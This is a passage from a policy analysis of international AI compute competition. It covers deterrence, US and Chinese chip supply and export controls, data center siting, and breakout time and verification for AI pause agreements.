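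The number of targets is a further problem. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and one of them later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The three also argued that a threat might not stop a determined state, because giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to an attack.

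Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A state that expects attacks has to spend money protecting its data centers, which leaves less for research. It might also choose less threatening methods. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. This reply is stronger than the case for bombing data centers, because blocking supply would also target replacement hardware.

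The other main dispute is about when to attack. AI improves gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, so a state could keep advancing in steps too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. They expect that stage to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to respond. MIRI replies that this stage might go too fast for that, and would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals could see those more easily, and could prevent a stockpile from forming instead of having to destroy it later.

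The ability to catch up quickly also reduces the motive for an attack because, as Delaney notes, a state that expects to follow closely behind the leader has less reason to risk a war. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, Hendrycks agreed that a small gap in capability would give states less incentive to attack. But he warned that if AI began to improve much faster, a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability. An attack that caused a three-month delay might then be worth the risk, because the delay could be as long as the whole lead.

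Production rates determine how long such a delay would keep the sides level. If a leader with four times its rival's compute lost three quarters of its chips, the two would be equal. But if each side's compute had been doubling every nine months, and both bought as many chips as they would have without the loss, the leader would have 2.5 times its rival's compute nine months later. To keep the sides level, an attacker would have to strike repeatedly, and each strike would risk escalation.

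*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little, rather than leaving AI projects exposed. Part of that resilience would be the ability to replace chips quickly. However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Fast rebuilding therefore isn't safe for either side if the rival still thinks it has to stop the leader.

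### Whether a compute gap remains a capability gap

All of these arguments assume that the side with more compute has better AI. Better methods complicate this because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If shared improvements halve that amount every m months, a follower reaches the leader's present capability after

capability delay = log₂(r) ÷ (1/d + 1/m)

Two findings by Mertens and colleagues give values for m. The 7.5-fold gain from shared techniques at the frontier means that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every ten months. The compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, which means it halves about every five months. If compute doubles every nine months, a fourfold gap puts the follower 18 months behind in chips, but only nine or ten months behind in capability at the frontier and six or seven at the modest level.

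*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that cheaper, openly released models have matched expensive private ones after a short delay, often less than a year. Shared methods shorten the delay, but they don't bring the follower level with the leader, because the leader benefits from them too. If the leader keeps its best methods secret, the delay is longer. A leader with four times the follower's compute and methods twice as efficient has eight times the effective compute.

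Fogelson and colleagues ask what happens in the long run if one developer's budget grows exponentially and another's stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and shared methods, but the richer developer's compute grows faster, so the ratio of their compute keeps rising. Whether the gap in capability lasts depends on how one measures capability. On a score with a maximum, such as the percentage of exam questions answered correctly, the developers eventually converge because both approach the maximum. On a measure without a maximum, the gap can last forever. It will last if the measure keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which grows extremely slowly.

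How far apart two systems look depends on the measure. Suppose one makes an error in 1 percent of steps and the other in 2 percent. On a test of single steps, they score 99 and 98 percent. But if any error makes a task fail, the first system has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while the second has an even chance at only about 34 steps. Similarly, a chess program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute adds nothing against people, but it still helps one program beat another.

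The value of a compute advantage in a race therefore depends on whether the prize goes to whoever reaches a fixed level of capability or to whoever is ahead. Many dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, may require only a fixed level. Followers will eventually reach it, so a compute advantage only delays them. But in cyber conflict, as in chess between programs, each side's success depends on how good the other is. Fogelson and colleagues exclude contests with a single winner from their framework, but they note that a developer with more compute could keep winning them by an ever smaller margin.

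These results apply to the long run, and gaps can widen for years before they narrow. Full automation of AI research is probably a fixed level too, so a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute might reach it less than a year after the leader if methods spread as they have in the past. Whether the leader wins would then depend on what it can do in those months that the follower can't reverse.

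## The balance between the United States, China and other states

A country's position in an AI race depends both on how much compute it has and on how fast it can add more, and few countries do well at both. China has far fewer AI chips than the United States but adds electricity generation much faster. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has money and energy and can open data centers quickly, but it has to import its chips, which requires American permission. Europe is short of both chips and grid connections.

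### Stock and speed in late 2026

The figures in the table are rough. The data center column covers all computing, not just AI, and comes from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities because published estimates of the country's capacity differed 15-fold.

| | AI chips | Data center capacity, end of 2026 | Time to open a data center | Scarcest input |
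|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 31 million H100e | 56 GW | 24 months | Chips, then grid connections |
| China | 3 to 3.5 million H100e, including smuggled chips | Over 24 GW | 1 to 2 years | Chips |
| Gulf states | No public count | Part of 14 GW for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 22 months in the UAE, before war delays | American export licences and security |
| European Union | Under 5% of world compute in 2025 | Part of the same 14 GW | 42 months in Germany | Grid connections |

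The American chip count assumes that the United States still had three quarters of the world's stock in September 2026. The opening times for the United States, the UAE and Germany come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They are measured from project approval and average the grid and on-site power cases described earlier. The Chinese times cover only construction.

China's chips are the hardest to count. Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, just over 5 percent of the world's stock. Huawei accounts for roughly 80 percent of Chinese production, and Epoch AI estimates that it will make about 0.88 million H100e in 2026. At that rate, Chinese designers together add about 1.1 million a year, which would have brought China's total to about 1.8 million by September 2026.

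Smuggling may have nearly doubled that. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be about 1.2 million H100e if they were all H100s, or 1.7 million if they were as efficient as the chips in Colossus 2. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

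Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's share higher, at 14 percent of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025. That figure seems to come from Pilz and colleagues' database, which is much less complete, so the estimate based on chip sales is probably better.

The United States has about ten times China's compute but adds about 25 times as much each year. The second figure assumes that the world makes 36 million H100e a year, the rate projected for the third quarter of 2026, and that the United States gets three quarters of them, or 27 million.

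Europe has very little AI computing capacity for the size of its economy. Its major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less compute than the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building large AI computing sites, and OpenAI's Abilene site received its first Nvidia chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 of the chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals.

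### China's advantage in electricity and construction

China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and almost two and a half times as much in 2024. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that this growth could help China narrow its gap with the United States in AI.

Building in China is also fast and cheap. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab planned for up to 800 megawatts. Its developer finished the first 120 megawatts within a year at a fifth of American costs. That saving presumably applies to the site and not to the chips. Computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of a data center's capital cost, so saving four fifths of the rest would lower the total by about 16 percent.

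The Chinese government helps by overriding local opposition, speeding up permits and directing capital. It has put more than $150 billion into the chip industry since 2014, and in 2024 it added a fund worth up to $47.5 billion. That is much less than the $720 billion to $740 billion that four American companies plan to spend in 2026, though the companies are spending mostly on data centers, while the Chinese money goes to chipmaking.

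China needs more electricity than the United States for the same computing capacity, because its chips are less efficient. Huawei's data center in Horinger provides about 0.48 million H100e per gigawatt of server power, compared with almost 1.2 million at Colossus 2. At Horinger's efficiency, a year of Chinese chip production, 1.1 million H100e, would need about 2.3 gigawatts, as much as nineteen projects the size of Galaxy's first phase. The high-tech zone around Galaxy had 22 data center projects under way when Tan and colleagues visited in September. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make.

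### Why China makes so few AI chips

US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC can with the process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements for the machines until after 2030.

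**Yield.** Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. Defects land on silicon roughly at random, so a larger piece, or die, is more likely to contain one:

yield of a larger die = (yield of a smaller die)^(ratio of their areas)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone die with an assumed yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of only 12 percent. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the example's defect density, the smaller dies would raise the yield of each die from 18 to 35 percent, but they leave less silicon for computing. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that SMIC gave AI chips a fairly small share of its capacity because phone processors, which are smaller, made better business sense.

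High-speed memory is the tightest limit on Chinese chip production in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the rest this year. The table gives its central estimate of how Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply | 750,000 |
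| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-speed memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-speed memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-speed memory | 80,000 |

Together these chips amount to less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). That is half of Huawei's estimated output of the chip for 2026, so the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make more. DeepSeek plans to use them to serve users, not to train models. It earlier tried to train a model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia when even Huawei's engineers couldn't get a run to finish.

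Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. If Huawei used only Chinese high-speed memory, it would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if it also smuggled in ten times that much memory, it would reach only 11 percent. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030, still far below what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

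These comparisons make Huawei look somewhat weaker than it is at running models, which depends heavily on how fast chips can read their memory. Measured by total memory speed, the chips Huawei could make with Chinese memory in 2028 would equal about 3 percent of Nvidia's output instead of 1 percent. Huawei also announced a faster schedule for its next chips in September 2026, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

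### The Horinger data center

Researchers can check these production figures against satellite images. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's flagship campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They inferred the servers' power from the cooling units visible in the images, as Epoch AI does in its other site estimates. They excluded one of the three zones because it had too little cooling for AI chips. The other two had four apparently complete buildings, with room for 286 megawatts.

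Three of the four buildings appeared to be running, judging by water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured blurs from moving fans. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, operators in the area fill about 76 percent of their racks. Applying that share to the three buildings gives 170 megawatts in use.

The images can't show which chips the site contains, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start running four months after they are sold. They estimated about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of an older model. A 910C counts as 0.76 H100e, so the site has about 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

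Horinger has an estimated 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2, and the upper end of the interval is 13 percent. Cottier and Bye conclude that Horinger will stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028. Epoch AI expects Horinger's fourth building to open in December 2026 and a fifth in early 2028, which would bring the site to the equivalent of 141,000 H100 chips.

Horinger is a slow-growing example, however. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That site has about 108,000 H100e and could reach 341,000 by the third quarter of 2027. The increase would take about a fifth of China's annual production. China can therefore still build some large sites while its share of world compute falls.

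### Export controls limit additions

In the formula for usable capacity, US controls on chip sales reduce q, the share of world output that China can buy, and US controls on lithography machines and memory reduce N, the output of China's own factories. Neither changes S, the stock of chips China already has.

Controls on additions to a country's computing capacity matter little at first, but they matter more each year if everyone else's additions keep growing. Suppose the United States starts with 31 million H100 equivalents and China with 3 million, and China adds a constant amount each year.

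| US compute doubles every | China adds each year | US lead after 1 year | US lead after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.1 million H100e | 19 times | 38 times |
| 9 months | 2.2 million | 15 times | 27 times |
| 24 months | 1.1 million | 11 times | 12 times |
| 24 months | 2.2 million | 8 times | 8 times |

In every row, the United States starts with about ten times as much compute as China. If American compute keeps doubling every nine months, that lead almost quadruples in two years, and it still grows a great deal if smuggling and renting double China's additions. If growth slows to a doubling every two years, the same smuggling and renting would shrink the lead.

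Renting has been a large gap in the export controls, because a Chinese company could use restricted chips in a country such as Malaysia without importing any. The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data center anywhere that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers.

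AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for Meta's long leases, that sum would rent about 1 million H100e for a year, or 200,000 for five years. Rented compute may therefore have equalled a substantial fraction of the compute China produces in a year, although some of that business may not have involved Chinese customers.

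Smuggling is harder to stop. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips in Singapore. Huawei also evaded the controls on manufacturing by using a Chinese proxy company to get about 3 million dies from TSMC, enough for the equivalent of about 1 million H100s, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). The November rule makes it harder for chip manufacturers to accept such orders from designers that the US government hasn't approved.

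### Whether the controls are worth it

Supporters of the controls can point to a growing gap between American and Chinese chips, which is widening for the reasons they predicted. The controls limit both how many chips Huawei can make and how good each one is. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in 2025, and published plans implied they would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Without the controls on chip sales, Chinese companies could use their country's cheap power and fast construction to run Nvidia chips on a large scale.

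Critics answer that the controls gave China a reason to stop depending on foreign suppliers. American Affairs (2026) argues that producing chipmaking equipment domestically is now Beijing's top industrial priority. Huawei has also gained customers that Nvidia lost, and it expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips help it find and fix weaknesses in its software, which would make the chips more useful even if their specifications stayed the same.

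A further objection, made in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, is that the controls are really aimed at advanced AI, not chips, and have achieved less by that standard. Everlyn and colleagues place Chinese models at the frontier. The capability-delay formula from the previous section helps explain how that is possible. A tenfold gap in compute puts China about 30 months behind in chips but, if methods spread as they have in the past, only 16 months behind in capability. This delay would be shorter if Chinese developers concentrated their compute better than American ones do. A 38-fold gap would raise the capability delay to about 25 months.

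The case for the controls is stronger over the next few years. To make up for the lost imports, Chinese suppliers would have to improve far faster than they do even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030. Relaxing the rules might not restore China's dependence on Nvidia. The US government licensed sales of the H200, a more powerful version of the H100, but by spring 2026 Nvidia had not shipped any. American rules required buyers to use the chips inside China, while the Chinese government had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. The critics' argument would be much stronger if growth in world chip output slowed, because China's own production could then catch up while the controls added little to the American lead.

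### Where a new data center is worth most

Chip supply is only one part of expansion speed, and companies can choose where to put the chips they buy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their financial model, described earlier, to rank ten countries by the value of the same 100-megawatt data center over its lifetime. The UAE came first, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, and Germany came last. Delay was the most important difference between countries, and changing the timelines changed the order:

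| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Baseline | UAE first, United States second, India fifth |
| US projects open 9 months sooner | United States first |
| US projects open 1 year later | United States fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India |
| Indian projects open 1 year sooner | India second |
| Short war delays UAE projects by 6 months | UAE 1.7% below the United States |
| Long war delays UAE projects by 1 year and raises costs | UAE sixth, 7.8% below the United States |

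A one-year delay lowers an American site's value by only about 5.5 percent, but this drops the United States three places, behind Finland, Canada and India. Those three countries must therefore be within about 5.5 percent of the United States. Small changes could reorder the countries near the top, though Germany's long delays are a clearer disadvantage.

The ranking compares the value of one more site, so it doesn't measure how many sites a country could support. A small country could rank high but run out of power after a few projects. The ranking also leaves out China and assumes that each country can get the chips. The times for opening a site exclude early permits and site selection, and assume a favorable location, such as Texas rather than Massachusetts.

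The UAE's lead depends heavily on these assumptions. Its government can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, which saves time. But the war with Iran disrupted its main ports and raised the price of war insurance 19-fold, and the baseline includes neither effect. The November rule also restored licence requirements for groups of countries that include the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so Washington can slow Gulf projects even when local officials approve them quickly.

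Phillips-Robins and colleagues use these results to argue for a coalition of democracies that would speed up approvals for one another's projects and share power, capital and supply chains. They want to shift computing capacity toward democracies rather than speed up AI overall. This is harder because the location they rank as most attractive is not a democracy.

### Dependence on Taiwan

Estimates of how fast any of these states can expand their computing capacity assume that a few suppliers keep operating, above all TSMC's factories in Taiwan. If those factories stopped, expansion in the United States, the Gulf and Europe would slow sharply at the same time, regardless of what each had done to secure power and permits. The capacity a country already had would then matter much more than how fast it could add to it.

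China would lose less, because the United States already keeps it from buying most of TSMC's output. But China has relied on Taiwan too. TSMC made many of the dies for the 910C, the model of chip at Horinger, and much of the 910C's memory came from South Korea. With Chinese memory alone, including the slower kind, Huawei would make about 0.5 million H100e a year at 2026 rates, a little over half its total.

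A halt in Taiwan would therefore undo much of what the export controls achieve. If the United States added no chips for two years and China kept adding 1.1 million H100e a year, the American lead would fall from about ten times to six, instead of rising to 38 times with continued growth. TSMC's new factories in Arizona and Japan would reduce the loss once they open.

The United States, in turn, depends on China for parts for electrical equipment. It imports most of its large transformers, and many of their critical parts come from China. A conflict over Taiwan could therefore delay new American power connections as well as new chips. European countries with long waits for grid connections would have to compete for the remaining transformers.

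## How expansion speed affects agreements to hold back

Rival states could agree to stop short of some dangerous level of AI instead of racing to add compute. Each would then worry that the other might secretly break the agreement. The faster a violator could start using enough compute to reach that level, the less time the other state would have to respond.

### Breakout time

Nuclear negotiators call this period breakout time. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) uses "breakout" for the step of producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the first restrictions in 2013, Iran would have needed two to three months to do this. The 2015 nuclear deal raised the time to about a year by limiting Iran's stock of enriched uranium and the centrifuges used to produce it. A former White House official wrote that the year was meant to leave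 time for an international response. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its programme, and by May 2025 US intelligence put the breakout time at "probably less than one week".

The measure has known weaknesses. Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) stresses that it describes what a country could do, not what it intends to do. The measure also leaves out the work of turning uranium into a weapon, which US officials thought would take Iran about a year. And it assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

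For AI, breakout time is the time a party would need to reach a forbidden level of capability after leaving an agreement. *AI breakout time* (2026), a forum post, proposes designing a pause around breakout time. Its target is two to three years, so that even if the estimate were badly wrong, other countries would have one year to react.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Uranium enrichment and advanced AI both depend on equipment that few suppliers can make. Chips are easier to control in this respect, because most specialised centrifuge parts have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier, while only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. It makes about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each.

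Most of the other differences make AI harder to control. Uranium also has civilian uses, but inspectors can distinguish fuel for power reactors, which is less than 5 percent fissile isotope, from weapons material, which is about 90 percent. AI chips have no such marker, and the same chip can run a commercial service one week and train a forbidden model the next without further processing. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI, and suggests an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

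Chips also stay useful for years, so a party to an agreement would start any expansion with the chips it already has. The world had about 42 million H100e in September 2026, and stopping production would not shrink that number much until the chips wore out. The closest nuclear parallel is uranium enriched to 20 percent, which has already had about 90 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran's stock of it was a major reason its breakout time was so short in 2013.

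The forbidden level is also much harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors count 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI system would take, and better methods keep lowering the amount. Knowledge is also hard to reverse. Even before the 2025 airstrikes, State Department officials said a return to the nuclear deal would no longer keep Iran a full year away from having enough uranium for a bomb, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. In AI, each model helps researchers build the next, so a party that is halfway to the forbidden level may need much less time to finish than it took to get that far.

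### Three kinds of limit

An agreement could limit how parties use their chips, how many chips they hold, or how many new ones the world makes. In the capacity model from the first section, a limit on use leaves the stock S in place, so a violator can redirect those chips within weeks. A cap on total chips lowers S. A limit on production lowers world output F and rules out new factories, N, but doesn't affect existing chips.

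Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times the size of Grok 4's. The example makes these assumptions:

- The party has 5 million H100e and can redirect four fifths of whatever it holds within a month.
- At 30 percent utilisation, the forbidden run takes 12.7 million H100e-months, or 1 million H100e running for a little over a year.
- A cap on total chips would leave the party with 0.5 million H100e.
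- If chip factories are still open, a party that breaks the cap can buy a quarter of world output at late 2026 rates, or 0.75 million H100e a month, and install the chips within three months.
- Other countries notice the violation after two months.

If the agreement limits how computing capacity is used, the party needs a month to redirect 4 million H100e and about 3.2 months to finish the run (12.7 million H100e-months ÷ 4 million H100e).

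| Limit | Breakout time | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Use only | 4 months | 2 months |
| Use only, after two years in which compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 months | None |
| Use and new production, after two years | 4 months | 2 months |
| Total chips, if the emptied sites keep their power | 8 months | 6 months |
| Total chips, if the party has to build new sites | 22 months | 20 months |
| Total chips and new production | 33 months | 31 months |

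The fifth row assumes that new gas-powered sites with room for 1 million H100e open after 18 months. In the last row, the party has only the 0.4 million H100e it can redirect, because building a new chip factory would take longer than the run.

A limit on use gives the least warning. Others may take longer than the assumed two months to notice a violation, since nothing outside the building has to change. The limit also affects parties unequally. On these assumptions, the United States, with perhaps 25 million H100e running, could finish the forbidden run in under two months, while China, with about 3 million, would need more than six months. Adding a production limit keeps the breakout time from shrinking but doesn't lengthen it. The long breakout times all require a party to give up most of its chips, and preferably the powered sites that held them.

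Better methods could undo even the strictest of these limits. If the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every ten months, as it has at the frontier, a system that now takes 10²⁸ FLOP would take about a fifth as much after two years. The 33 months would become seven. Methods would probably improve more slowly with so few chips for experiments, but an agreement that covers only hardware would still need tightening over time.

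*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes restricting research as well. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². It also tracks new chips from the factory and lets nobody keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need more than six years to complete a training run of the banned size, so the chip limit supports the training ban. The ban would require a large sacrifice, because many models released by 2025 had already exceeded its limit.

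Treaties also usually let members leave after giving notice. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) bases the notice period for an AI agreement on construction times. He considers a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a site for them. The fastest frontier site so far took about four months to build, so he recommends four months' notice, which would let members resume development in time to stay ahead. That is relatively short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements. Scher and colleagues chose 12 months. A shorter notice period lets members respond sooner to outsiders, but gives them less warning when another member leaves.

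### How growing compute runs down the clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies an agreement between two countries that limits how they use compute while their compute keeps growing. Both stop research on more capable models and continue safety research, so the gap between them stays fixed. Gan then uses a model to calculate how much time the leader would have to respond if the follower secretly resumed research on more capable models.

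1. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to complete the takeoff period from Gan's model of racing labs, which ends with AI that surpasses human scientists. The follower is six months behind.
2. Compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. Research speeds up only with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every 12 months.
3. A follower that cheats advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work. The second source provides 81 percent of its progress at first but fades as the gap closes. Catching up with the paused leader therefore takes 12 months, twice the original lag.
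4. A follower that starts cheating later has more compute. Its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap hasn't changed.

The leader has this whole catch-up time to respond if it can restart its own research immediately. If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they discover it within a catch-up time of w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

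Gan gives each outcome a value: 2.5 for continued cooperation, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 1 for an open race. A cheater that inspectors catch in time ends up in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

m × w = ln[(3.2 − 1) ÷ (2.5 − 1)] ≈ 0.383

If the window halves, inspectors have to double their monthly rate of discovery, m, because m times the window in months must be at least 0.383. Each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27 × m. It will therefore accept a rate of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. At that rate, the window has to be at least about 6.9 months.

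| Months into the pause | Window for responding | Discovery rate needed per month | Do both countries still gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Other assumptions move the date considerably:

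| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never holds |

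At month 31.8 the planned 36-month pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart before a cheater caught up.

The main lesson for verification is that a fixed inspection standard becomes inadequate over time. A system that takes ten months to find a violation is fast enough on the first day, when the window is 12 months, but too slow a year later. Nuclear inspectors already follow a similar principle. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the rule that detection time should roughly match the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore aims to detect diversion within one month, three months or a year, depending on the material. Those categories stay the same for decades, but an AI agreement would have to shorten its deadlines as chips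 accumulated.

The window shrinks only because Gan assumes that compute grows during the pause. If it didn't, a follower that cheated in the second year would be no faster than one that cheated on the first day, so a production limit would keep the window from shrinking. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which matches OpenAI's recent growth. The world's stock of compute doubles every nine months, so the window might shrink more slowly in practice.

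The date of 18.9 months is much less secure. Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost for illustration, and no evidence supports those numbers. Gan also treats overtaking a paused leader as decisive. But in the same scenario, a leader that waits the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the final level first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

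The threat to restart may not be believable either. In the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. If governments accepted that figure, a leader that discovered cheating in the first six months would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, and the follower would know it. The agreement could then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Even in the main example, a 32 percent chance of discovering a violation in time is enough to deter it, but a country that cheated anyway would then succeed about two times in three.

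### What outsiders can see

Large sites are easy to find. Epoch AI notes that satellites can photograph a gigawatt data center's cooling equipment, and that building one involves thousands of people from many organisations. About 3,000 people were working at the Abilene site in July 2025. Epoch AI considers the Manhattan Project a poor comparison because a gigawatt data center would be much harder to keep secret.

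Satellites are less helpful once a site is open, because outsiders often don't know who is using the compute or for what. Even the number of chips can be hard to determine, as shown by the fourfold range in the estimate for Huawei's Horinger site. Satellite images can therefore help enforce a ban on new sites, but they can't show whether a developer has switched its compute from serving users to training.

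In a companion paper, Gan lists what inspectors would have to establish under various rules. They would have to show that no compute trains or improves models during a pause in which all compute serves customers. They would have to check how each lab classifies its work if a rule reserves minimum shares of compute for customers and safety. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the size of a party's compute and the properties of its training runs among the things verification might cover. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to chips at first, but hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips could later replace some of the inspectors' work.

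Small or scattered computing capacity is hard to spot in satellite images, so checks on it would depend on sales records, declarations and people with inside knowledge. How much this capacity matters depends on how large a training run the agreement forbids. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100e outside the agreement would take more than ten years to complete the forbidden run, or about two years if methods became five times as efficient.

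Export controls suggest that governments struggle to track chips, since smugglers may have brought chips totaling more than twice the example's cap into China. But the controls had no Chinese support, and chipmakers had no general duty to track each chip after selling it. An agreement could require both China's cooperation and tracking by chipmakers, though a government that wanted to cheat would still be a problem because it would control the local records.

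### Fragile agreements and concentrated factories

The strongest warning about fast expansion concerns the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040 but deliberately allow computing capacity to grow quickly. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the deal would hold software back from about 2030 while compute grew 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The extra compute could make AI systems more capable in ways that people can monitor more easily.

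Forethought objects that all this compute would be ready for anyone who broke the deal. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an explosion of AI-driven software progress about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Fear that a rival might start one would give each side a reason to start first. Gan's square-root rule gives longer times, about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040, but even five weeks is little time for governments to agree on what has happened and respond.

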